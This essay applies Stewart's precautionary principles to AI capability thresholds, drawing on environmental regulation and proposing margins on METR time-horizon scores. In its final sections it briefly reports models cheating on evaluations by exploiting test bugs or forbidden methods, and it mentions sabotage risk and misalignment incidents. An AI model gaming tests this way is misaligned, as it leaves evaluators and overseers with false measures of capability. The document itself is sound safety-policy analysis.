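# Stewart's margin-of-safety and best-available-technology precautionary principles, applied to dangerous-capability thresholds in AI

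## What did Stewart distinguish, and what is a capability threshold?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against a possible harm before anyone has established that the harm is real. It grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s and spread into treaties and declarations. In his 2003 article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed to at least fourteen international documents containing some variant of it. The variants differ a good deal in strength. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, issued by a meeting of environmentalists in 1998, adds that the proponent of an activity should carry the burden of proof.

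Companies that build the most capable AI models now face the same kind of decision. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Sometimes a test clearly shows such a capability. Often the evidence is inconclusive but too strong to dismiss, and the developer still has to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

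Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reported the company's tests of the model in September, contains a judgement of this kind. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesize a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

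The next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which people used the model on hard research tasks, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Thirteen of the 16 participants in that task said they could not have finished it in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described pervasive failures of judgement in the model's work. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed that the model fell short of the higher level, but wanted "clarity on what kind of higher number" would have changed the verdict.

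A low score also rules out less than it seems to, because testers may get less out of a model than a determined user could. This difference is called the elicitation gap. Anthropic (2026) gives an example from 2024 in its log of safety policy changes: some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or sampling several answers and keeping the best. The company thought the effect was probably small. In February 2026 it acknowledged a broader difficulty in the same log. It had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

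More testing would settle some of these cases, but seldom before the developer has to decide. In the meantime, the developer needs a rule for how much evidence requires it to act and what measures it must take. Environmental regulators have worked under two such rules for decades.

### Stewart's four versions

In *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, the environmental lawyer Richard Stewart (2002, p. 76) sorted the precautionary principle into four versions, which Sunstein restated in 2003. To see how they differ, suppose a factory discharges a solvent into a river, and nobody knows whether it harms people downstream.

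The non-preclusion version lets a regulator act anyway. Uncertainty about a risk of substantial harm does not bar regulation, and that is all the version provides. It imposes nothing on the factory. (Sunstein's printed text has "absence of scientific uncertainty" here, evidently a slip for "certainty", since the rule makes no sense otherwise.)

The margin-of-safety version limits the discharge. In Sunstein's wording, regulation should keep an activity "below the level at which adverse effects have not been found or predicted". Suppose studies find harm at 40 micrograms of solvent per litre of water and none at 20. The margin-of-safety version calls for a limit under 20, since the studies may have missed something. A limit of 39 would be only just below the level of known harm, and even a limit of 20 would rely completely on the finding of no harm.

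Under the best-available-technology version, the regulator looks at the factory's equipment instead of the river. An activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm must have the best available controls, unless its proponents can show that it presents "no appreciable risk". The regulator doesn't need to find a harmless level first. The prohibitory version covers the same activities and allows the same exception, but the regulator bans the discharge instead of requiring controls.

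Stewart described the strong versions, which impose technology controls or prohibitions on uncertain risks, to reject them as conceptually unsound and bad for social welfare. Stewart and Sunstein were both writing about health and environmental regulation, so applying any of the four versions to AI models is an inference that neither made.

Sunstein observed that the versions differ in the level of uncertainty that triggers a response and in the tool the regulator uses. One can change without the other, as in the best-available-technology and prohibitory versions, which share a trigger but use different tools. "For every regulatory tool," Sunstein wrote, "there is a corresponding precautionary principle", and he added two versions. Under an information-disclosure version, anyone who subjects people to a potential risk must give them the relevant information. Under an economic-incentive version,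 regulators use incentives to reduce doubtful risks.

Applied to AI, the observation separates the question of when safeguards are required from the question of which safeguards to use, which developers tend to answer together. A company can run the best request filters in the industry without a rule for when a model must have them, or define a danger level with great care but stay vague about the safeguards that follow. Whether a developer can use either of Stewart's two middle versions to decide *when* to act depends on the trigger, which their wording barely specifies.

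| Version | What starts the duty | What it requires | Who must prove what | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Nothing; it permits regulation of a risk of substantial harm without compelling it | No particular measure | The regulator makes the case for acting, short of certainty | Not stated |
| Margin of safety | A level of activity at which studies have found or predicted no harm | Keeping the activity below that level, by a margin of unstated size | Not stated | Not stated |
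| Best available technology | An uncertain potential for substantial harm, of unstated plausibility | The best available controls | Proponents must show that there is no appreciable risk | That showing |
| Prohibitory | An uncertain potential for substantial harm, of unstated plausibility | A ban | Proponents must show that there is no appreciable risk | That showing |

The phrase "uncertain potential" does not specify how plausible the harm must be, so it covers everything from a strong suspicion to a convincing story. To avoid an absurd reading of strong precaution, Sunstein supposed that a risk must reach some threshold of scientific plausibility, so that one person's alarm is not enough. But he called this burden minimal and put no figure on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* entry also lists how plausible the harm must be among the questions that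 official formulations of the principle leave open.

The question remains even when the stakes are large. Sunstein grants that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. The expected toll is one death. A developer with inconclusive tests doesn't know the probability. If it guesses 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is 100 deaths, and if it guesses 1 in 10 million, the expected toll is a hundredth of a death. Two careful people could make those two guesses about the same model, and the best-available-technology version does not specify which of them should act.

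The principle also leaves the size of the margin open. Sunstein describes a continuum from a small margin that counteracts likely risks to a large one that prevents worst cases. In the river example, limits of 19 and 0.2 both satisfy the text. AI developers already use this vocabulary. Anthropic wrote that it had "opted for a wider safety margin" in the classifiers that screen Fable 5.1's cybersecurity work, because the model had become more capable in that area, and accepted that they would block some benign requests. That margin applies to the classifiers, whereas a margin on the capability itself would mean acting while the model still tested below the level of concern, and someone would have to choose how far below.

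The best-available-technology version also depends on what "appreciable" means. Sunstein remarked of the Wingspread Declaration that everything depends on what those with the burden of proof must show, and the same is true here. If a risk is appreciable whenever someone can describe it, no proponent can ever escape the duty, and the exception is empty. A proponent with good data might escape if the word means a chance above some figure. An AI developer would have to rely largely on negative test results, and the elicitation gap makes those weaker evidence.

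### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

AI developers have written their own rules, mostly without reference to this literature. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests models for severe risks and what it does about the results. Its central element is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the framework calls for stronger mitigations. A mitigation is any measure that lowers a risk, such as filtering requests, limiting access, or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. To judge whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer runs evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do. They range from exam questions to trials of uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it.

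Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on July 8, has four capability thresholds. A system reaches the first if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic's plan for models that reach this threshold includes classifiers, access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security controls. A separate column lists what the whole industry ought to do, which Anthropic no longer commits to doing on its own.

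The second threshold concerns novel weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. To meet it, a model must let a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's footnotes explain that a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programs, that "a small number" means hundreds, and that "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

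Other developers have set their first threshold at roughly the same level. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gave novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the first such level for weapons of mass destruction if it gave actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale.

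Each of these definitions describes a real-world situation, such as a novice succeeding or a team no longer needing the specialist, and none includes a test score. The developer has to infer from evaluations whether that situation has arrived. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and it asks instead for a strong argument about safety. This approach deliberately leaves Mowshowitz's request for a number unanswered.

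A framework therefore needs a trigger as well as a threshold. The trigger is the evidence that obliges the developer to act, and it may fall short of proof that the model has crossed the threshold. The two can differ widely, as they do in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The company treats this threshold as met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, AI progress accelerates to double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" this acceleration. Doubling the rate means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, so at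 double the rate it grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

That last verb became important in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold. The company based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says that this model alone did not meet the threshold, but calls that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true. The company relied on a forecast to declare the threshold met, and it judged that no released model had shown the capability.

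A trigger can also have several levels. Sunstein, discussing weak versions of the precautionary principle, suggested matching the response to the strength of the evidence, with more research for weak evidence, public disclosure for somewhat stronger evidence, and controls for still stronger evidence. Similarly, Anthropic says it might be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with less demanding mitigations.

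Capability thresholds are easy to confuse with compute thresholds and risk thresholds. A compute threshold is based on how much arithmetic is used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. A developer can calculate that figure before training starts, and there is little to dispute about it, but it measures an input and gives only a rough idea of what the finished model can do.

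A risk threshold limits the probability or amount of harm itself. Sunstein gives an example from American food law, where the Food and Drug Administration interpreted a ban on carcinogenic additives as covering only those that posed a cancer risk above one in a million. A risk threshold for an AI model would have to account for who uses the model, what they intend and how well the safeguards work. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Anthropic offers Fable to the public with safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and gives direct access to the more permissive Mythos only to vetted people and organizations. Both versions fall on the same side of every capability threshold because their underlying abilities are identical, but their residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after mitigations, can differ. An estimate of risk can also change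 when no ability has changed. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

One official AI document, the European Commission's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models, does invoke the precautionary principle by name. Developers can sign the code to show compliance with the AI Act. In recital (g) of its safety and security chapter, signatories recognise the principle's importance for systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the available data. The only practical consequence stated there is that signatories should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify such risks. This affects which risks a developer looks for, but the recital does not set the level of evidence at which developers must apply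 a mitigation, or specify which of Stewart's versions of the principle it means.

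## How have environmental regulators applied the two versions?

Stewart's wording doesn't specify how wide a margin of safety should be or which controls count as the best available. Regulators have had to decide both, because a factory's permit must set numerical limits. They used a standard procedure from toxicology to set margins, and they judged the best available technology by what the better plants in an industry had already achieved.

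### From a harmless dose to a limit

To find a safe daily dose of a chemical, toxicologists usually start with animals. Suppose they give groups of rats 0, 1, 5 or 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg) a day, and find liver damage at 25 but none at 5. They call 5 mg/kg the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL, meaning the highest tested dose at which they saw no harm. Then they divide it by uncertainty factors, usually 10 for differences between animals and humans and another 10 for differences among people:

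5 mg/kg a day ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.05 mg/kg a day

For an adult who weighs 70 kilograms, the limit comes to 3.5 milligrams a day.

The factor for animals allows for people being up to ten times as sensitive as the rats. The factor for people protects infants, the sick and others who react at lower doses than the average person. World Health Organization guidance splits each factor into one part for how the body absorbs and clears the chemical and another for how the tissues respond. In the animal factor, these parts are 4 and 2.5, which multiply to 10. If measurements show that people clear the chemical just as rats do, toxicologists can replace the 4 with 1, which lowers the total factor from 100 to 25 and raises the limit to 0.2 mg/kg.

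Missing evidence lowers the limit. If the rats had shown damage at 5 mg/kg and nobody had tested a lower dose, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would typically add another factor of up to 10, for a limit as low as 0.005 mg/kg. It can add more if a study ended too soon or the fertility data have gaps. In 2002 an EPA technical panel recommended capping the combined factor at 3,000. It also advised the agency not to derive a limit when four or more gaps each called for a full factor of 10, at which point the result would mostly reflect ignorance.

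The NOAEL depends on the size of the study. If a dose harms one rat in ten, a group of 10 rats will show no harm about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35), while a group of 50 will show none only about 0.5% of the time. So a company can get a higher NOAEL, and a looser limit, by running a smaller study. Many regulators now prefer a benchmark dose for this reason. They fit a curve to all the results, estimate the dose that would harm, say, an extra 10% of the animals, and start from the low end of the uncertainty range around that estimate. A smaller study usually has a wider range, so the starting dose is lower and the limit is stricter.

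A margin of safety works only if scientists can measure the dose and know how harm changes with it, and if some range of doses is harmless. Someone must also be able to lower the dose, for instance by using less of a food additive or fitting a filter to a chimney. Many carcinogens have no known harmless range. Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992) explain in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* that EPA generally assumed a carcinogen had no safe threshold unless strong evidence pointed to one. Under that assumption, only a dose of zero carries no risk. Dividing the dose by 100 cuts the risk to roughly a hundredth, and someone must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

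### The margin in law

Section 109 of the US Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit common air pollutants to levels that protect public health, "allowing an adequate margin of safety". The agency set its limit for lead in 1978, and the industry sued. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the case in *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA* (1980), which sets out the science EPA relied on. In children, lead began to interfere with the chemistry of red blood cells at 15 to 20 micrograms per decilitre of blood. Anaemia appeared at about 40, and behavioural and neurological deficits at 50 to 60.

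EPA calculated its limit for lead in air from the amount of lead in children's blood. It took 30 micrograms per decilitre as the most any child should have, and aimed to keep 99.5% of children below that level. Blood lead varies a good deal among children who breathe the same air, so the average had to be much lower, at 15 micrograms. Food, dust and other sources already accounted for about 12, which left 3 for the air. Each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air adds about 2 micrograms per decilitre to a child's blood, so EPA set the limit at 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre.

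EPA built in caution through several separate choices, such as 30 instead of 40 and 99.5% instead of 95%, rather than by dividing by 100. The lead companies argued that EPA should have considered whether they could afford the standard or had the technology to meet it. The court disagreed, and left both the definition of an adverse effect and the size of the margin to the agency. It held that Congress had directed the administrator "to err on the side of caution", a passage Ashford quotes with approval in *The Legacy of the Precautionary Principle in US Law*. When EPA announced the standard, it acknowledged that some smelters might be unable to meet it, technically or economically. A margin of safety can therefore require controls that nobody has yet built. It can also prove too small. In 2008 EPA cut the lead limit to 0.15, a tenth of the level the court had upheld.

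The critics mainly complained that nobody could say how big a margin should be. *Margin of Safety as a Risk-Management Concept in Environmental Legislation* (Thompson, 1979) traced the phrase to engineering. Federal law had required a proper margin of safety for the cables of mine hoists. Engineers can test cables to destruction and measure how much their strength varies, so they know what the margin has to cover. A pollution margin has to cover hazards that research has not yet identified and whose size no test can measure. John Middleton, the official who proposed the idea to Congress, told senators that the size of the margin was "always debatable".

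Even the conventional safety factors rest on habit. Thompson cites the risk scholar William Lowrance, who remarked that experts setting radiation limits often choose one-tenth and never one-eleventh. At a 1976 hearing on PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, the toxicologist Nisbet testified that one of the two conventional factors of 10 should be at least 20. Nisbet also wanted additional factors but did not know how large they should be.

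Thompson also argued that the phrase allowed officials to weigh costs without admitting it. The best example is the ozone standard. In January 1978 EPA's health panel saw no compelling reason to change the existing limit of 0.08 parts per million, which it said already left very little margin. Harm was likely at 0.15 to 0.25 and possible at 0.10. A year later the administrator raised the limit to 0.12. EPA had estimated that even this standard would cost industry $4.5 billion a year by 1987. The administrator acknowledged pressure from the White House for a laxer standard but maintained that cost had played no part. The agency's experts put the probability of adverse health effects at 0.27 under the old limit and 0.76 under the new one.

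Thompson proposed weighing costs and benefits openly, under closer control by Congress. That would have made the ozone decision more honest, but EPA would still have had to estimate the probability of harm, and its experts disagreed widely about it. One put the chance that ozone at 0.12 ppm would lower people's resistance to infection below 0.5%, and another put it above 80%.

A wider margin is also not always safer. Sunstein warns that several margins together can increase other risks, for example by leading people to switch to a more dangerous product.

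### What "best available" means

By the time Thompson wrote, EPA had started to use the best-available-technology version to fill the gap in the margin-of-safety version. In a 1976 proposal on toxic water pollutants, it described the "ample margin" required by law as an elastic concept. It argued that the best that control technology could do was a logical place to stop between a total ban and the point where harm begins. The following year, the D.C. Circuit accepted similar reasoning on asbestos. EPA required demolition crews to wet buildings down, but waived the rule in freezing weather because the ice endangered workers. Thompson observed that the court asked whether EPA had required the best available method and paid little attention to whether the public still had a margin of safety.

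The US Clean Water Act explicitly bases its standard on technology, requiring factories that discharge toxic pollutants to meet limits that reflect the "best available technology economically achievable". EPA groups factories by industry, studies the treatment systems in use, and chooses the best-performing system that the industry can afford. It may choose a system that only one plant uses, or one that has worked in a different industry. It then sets a numerical limit based on that system's performance, which factories may meet by any method.

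EPA considers cost mainly to judge what the industry can afford. It must take into account the cost of the controls, along with factors such as the age of the equipment and the energy required, but it doesn't have to show that cleaner water is worth the money. The same law has a weaker standard, based on the "best practicable" technology, that does require EPA to compare the total cost with the benefits of reducing pollution.

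The European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 refers to best available *techniques*, which include how operators design, maintain, run and close a plant. "Best" means most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. "Available" means developed on a scale that makes the technique economically and technically viable for the industry, considering costs and advantages. Governments, companies and environmental groups exchange data on working plants through a European Commission office in Seville, and the Commission then adopts a range of emission levels for each industry. National authorities must keep permits within that range, but they can allow higher emissions where a plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost disproportionate to the environmental benefit.

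Both laws are stricter in one respect than Stewart's version, which exempts a proponent who can show no appreciable risk. An American paper mill generally can't escape its technology limits by showing that the river is large enough to dilute its waste. Officials therefore don't have to argue about each river, but some mills pay for controls that do little good.

Before Stewart sorted the precautionary principle into four versions, he and fellow law professor Bruce Ackerman argued in *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985) that uniform technology rules wasted many billions of dollars a year, because they ignore differences in what it costs plants to cut pollution and in how much harm the pollution does. If two plants must each cut 10 tons, at $1,000 a ton for one and $9,000 a ton for the other, the total cost is $100,000. If the first plant could cut all 20 tons at $1,000 a ton, the total would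 be $20,000. Ackerman and Stewart wanted companies to trade pollution permits, which would shift the cuts to the cheaper plant.

They also thought that the rules gave companies little reason to invent better controls. A company gains nothing by emitting less than its limit, and if it develops a better method, the regulator may make that the new minimum. New plants usually face stricter limits than old ones, so companies also have a reason to keep old plants running.

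Ackerman and Stewart were answering Howard Latin, another law professor, who had argued earlier in 1985 that critics were comparing real technology rules with an ideal alternative. Regulators seldom have the information they need to adjust limits to each plant and place. Wendy Wagner made a fuller defence of technology standards in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* in 2000, arguing that regulators can write them faster and enforce them more easily than standards that depend on estimates of harm. Engineers can check whether a filter works, but disputes about cancers at very low doses can continue for decades.

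The criticism about cost is strongest where a ton of pollution does the same damage wherever it comes from. It is weaker for toxic air pollutants, which are most concentrated near their source. If the cheaper plant in the example cut all 20 tons, people living beside the other plant would breathe the same air as before. The criticism about innovation applies in both cases, and the defenders have a weaker response to it. A regulator can revise the standard as controls improve, but someone must first have a reason to improve them.

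### Section 112: a margin first, then technology

Congress tried both approaches on the same toxic air pollutants, under section 112 of the Clean Air Act. The 1970 version covered pollutants that might increase deaths or serious illness, so EPA could act without proof of harm. Once EPA listed a pollutant, it had about six months to propose a standard and another six to finish it. The standard had to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". Existing plants then had 90 days to comply, although EPA could grant waivers of up to two years.

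The section did not mention cost, and Senator Edmund Muskie told the Senate that a plant without a way to control its emissions might have to close. For a carcinogen without a known safe level, the ample margin seemed to require zero emissions. The law required little evidence to trigger this drastic consequence, but EPA rarely invoked the section. Wichers and colleagues write that EPA delayed listing pollutants and, expecting lawsuits from industry, commissioned ever more elaborate studies before it set a standard. Because the consequences were so severe, EPA in practice demanded more evidence than the law required.

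By 1990 EPA had listed eight pollutants and regulated seven: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, radionuclides and inorganic arsenic. It had not issued a standard for the eighth, coke oven emissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) and EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* both give the figure of seven. Even for those seven, the standards covered only certain sources. Industry was reporting more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic air emissions a year. The margin of safety contributed to the delay, but so did slow rulemaking under every administrator and many observers' doubts that toxic emissions were a widespread problem.

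Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, became the test case. The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) recounts how EPA tried to avoid a ban. The agency knew that the gas caused cancer and could find no safe level. It estimated that uncontrolled plants caused from less than one to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living nearby. In 1976 it required the best available control technology, which would cut emissions by 95%. If cancers fell in proportion, the upper estimate would drop from 20 a year to one. But EPA never said whether one a year was acceptable, or explained how its standard provided an ample margin of safety.

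After an environmental group sued and settled, EPA proposed in 1977 to halve the main limit, from 10 parts per million to 5, with an eventual goal of zero. It took no final action for more than seven years, then withdrew the proposal in 1985 because of cost and the lack of proven technology. The Natural Resources Defense Council, another environmental group, sued. In November 1986 a panel of judges found the agency's reliance on cost reasonable, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1986). Eleven judges of the same court reheard the case and reversed that result in July 1987.

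The eleven judges rejected both sides' readings of the law. They held that uncertainty did not oblige EPA to ban all emissions, contrary to the environmental group's claim, and that EPA could not simply adopt the best available technology and call the result safe. EPA first had to decide what level of risk was acceptable, looking only at health. It then had to set a standard at or below that level with an ample margin of safety, and at this step it could consider cost and technology.

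The court held that "safe" did not have to mean free of risk, but it declined to say how much risk was acceptable. In its 1989 rule on benzene, EPA said it would normally treat a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person as acceptable. In the second step, the agency would try to reduce the risk to below 1 in a million for as many people as possible.

Ashford thinks the court invented the idea of acceptable risk in this ruling and so softened a strict law. Wichers and colleagues thought the ruling left EPA facing the same policy choices as before. In *Vinyl Chloride*, Marchant and Brownell (1989) saw an opportunity for rational decisions after years of dispute about what the agency could consider. The ruling did at least separate two questions that EPA had merged. A 95% cut measures how well the controls work, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining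 5% is tolerable.

### What the 1990 law changed

In 1990 Congress rewrote the section to list 189 pollutants and require EPA to set technology standards for the industries that emitted them. A plant now falls under the main standards if it could emit 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant, or 25 tons of any combination. The standards must achieve "the maximum degree of reduction in emissions", considering cost, energy use and other factors.

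Congress also set a minimum strictness, called the floor. Under the U.S. Code (2009), a standard for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of those for which EPA has data. In industries with fewer than 30 plants, the floor is the average of the best five. If EPA has data for all 50 plants in an industry, the best 12% is six plants. If those six emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams of a pollutant per ton of product, the average is 4, so the limit for existing plants can be no higher than 4 grams. EPA can consider cost when it decides whether to set a lower limit, but not to justify a higher one. A new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant.

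The calculation leaves out plants that only recently met the strictest existing pollution standard. This partly protects companies from the problem Ackerman and Stewart described, because one company's new equipment doesn't immediately tighten the limit for its rivals.

EPA could now write a standard without estimating how many cancers a plant caused. It needed to know which controls existed, how well they worked and what they cost, and plants could supply much of that information. Toxicology still mattered at an earlier step, in choosing which substances to list. Scientists had to judge that a substance could cause serious harm, but they didn't have to find its safe level. The list began as 224 substances that a Senate committee had taken from three databases. EPA then removed those with low toxicity and exposure, and added others from its own screening studies.

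The list and the tonnage limits identify the activities that have what Stewart, twelve years later, called an "uncertain potential for substantial harm". They can be wrong about a particular plant, but an inspector can apply them without settling the science. The statute also quantifies the exception for activities with no appreciable risk by letting EPA remove an industry from the list if none of its plants exposes anyone to a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million. EPA can remove a pollutant only if there is adequate data that it can't reasonably be expected to cause harm. Since 1990 EPA has removed four substances and added one.

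The Congressional Research Service gives two counts of the industry categories that the new programme's standards now cover, one above 100 and the other above 230. Even the lower count represents far more activity than the previous twenty years produced. Measured by the number of standards, Wichers and colleagues were wrong to suspect that the new programme might prove no more effective than the old one.

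The change to technology standards only partly explains why EPA issued more standards, however. Congress also chose the pollutants itself, so EPA could no longer delay listing them, and required standards for 40 categories within two years and for all categories within ten. EPA still finished the first round several years late. With a compulsory list and deadlines, it would probably have issued more health-based standards too, although it would have had to determine an acceptable level for each of the 189 pollutants.

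Curtis Moore, a former counsel to the Senate environment committee, complained that under the new approach in the 1990 amendments, the supposed limits of technology restricted how much protection people received. If even the best plants in an industry control a pollutant badly, EPA can model its standard on them, comply fully with the 12% rule, and still leave people nearby at serious risk.

Congress had partly anticipated this objection. Within eight years of setting a technology standard for large plants, EPA must estimate the remaining risk and decide whether people have an ample margin of safety. The agency generally applies the numbers from its benzene rule. It must eliminate lifetime cancer risks above 1 in 10,000, can ignore those below 1 in a million, and has discretion in between. Among 100,000 people, the higher risk would lead to about 10 cancer cases and the lower risk to an expected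 0.1.

In the review, EPA again faces the questions about dose and harm that had stalled the original programme, but the technology standard already protects people while it works on the answers. Setting the standard first means that slow science does less harm. EPA still needs the science, because it can't tell from data on filters and chimneys whether the remaining emissions are safe.

Even so, the law requires EPA to review the residual risk only once for each standard, but to review the technology at least every eight years. A risk review can therefore become outdated, as happened with ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilize medical equipment. EPA completed its required risk review for commercial sterilizers in 2006. Ten years later, its scientists concluded that the gas was dozens of times more potent as a carcinogen than the agency had assumed. The law did not require EPA to review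 the risk again, but the agency did so on its own initiative for a rule it issued in 2024.

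## Can a margin of safety be set on a capability evaluation?

A toxicologist finds a dose that harms no rats and divides it by 100. An AI developer could do something similar with a test score by deciding how capable a model must be to cause concern, dividing that level by factors for what the tests might miss, and starting mitigations when a model reaches the lower figure. Stewart never proposed this, and the formula below is an inference from the margin-of-safety version of the precautionary principle.

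The calculation needs a scale on which it makes sense to divide values. A score of 45% on a biology exam doesn't indicate half the danger of a score of 90%. The closest equivalent to a dose in AI testing is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time the tasks took people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a skilled professional needs, and the model may finish much sooner.

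### From a level of concern to a trigger

Suppose a developer decides that any model able to do 40-hour tasks needs stronger mitigations. Call this level of concern T. If the developer waits for a test result of 40 hours, it may act too late. The test may have read low, because it contained few long tasks or because the human times were wrong. The elicitation gap may have hidden part of what the model can do. And the developer's models will improve before the next round of tests. Let m, e and g be the factors by which measurement error, the elicitation gap and growth could each raise the real figure above the measured one. Then:

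trigger score = T ÷ (m × e × g)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the true horizon could be twice the measured one (m = 2), better elicitation could lengthen it by half (e = 1.5), and it could double before the next test (g = 2). The total margin is 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6, and the trigger is 40 ÷ 6 ≈ 6.7 hours.

Multiplying m by e assumes that both errors are at their worst together. If they are independent, that is unlikely, and the developer can combine them on a log scale instead:

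√((ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²) ≈ 0.80, and exp(0.80) ≈ 2.2

The two errors then require a factor of 2.2 instead of 3. Growth isn't an error, so it stays outside the square root, and the trigger rises to 40 ÷ (2.2 × 2) ≈ 9 hours.

This method slightly favors the developer because it treats the elicitation gap like measurement error, which can go either way. The gap can only make testers underestimate a model, since they can't get more out of it than it can do. Suppose they typically underestimate its capability by a factor of 1.3, and by 1.5 in a bad case. The factor of 1.3 is always present, so it multiplies in full, and only the remaining factor of 1.15 belongs under the square root. That puts the trigger at about 7.6 hours.

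Growth between tests affects the trigger more than this refinement does. If the horizon could quadruple between tests, the original trigger of 6.7 hours would fall to 3.3 hours. If horizons double every d months and tests are t months apart, the growth factor is g = 2<sup>t/d</sup>, so doubling the interval between tests squares the factor.

### How large the factors are

A factor of 2 for measurement error was about right for models that could do a few hours of work. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and estimated its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The top of that range is 2.2 times the estimate. The estimate also depended on choices that the interval doesn't cover. Excluding seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting runs where the model cheated as successful raised it to 3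 hours 50 minutes. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for an older model, GPT-5, rose by 55%.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

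The error grows as models approach the end of the test. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, the top of which is 5.5 times the estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, described the benchmark as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already solve most of it. Even after METR enlarged the set, only 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer. METR (2026) noted in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

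A developer worried about 40-hour tasks couldn't have set its trigger at 40 hours, because the test didn't reach that far. The test was unreliable above 16 hours, so the margin would have had to be at least a factor of 40 ÷ 16 = 2.5. A second use of the margin here is to bring the trigger down to a level where the test still works.

Longer tests don't remove every problem. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the tests, or used methods that the tasks ruled out, more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

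| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
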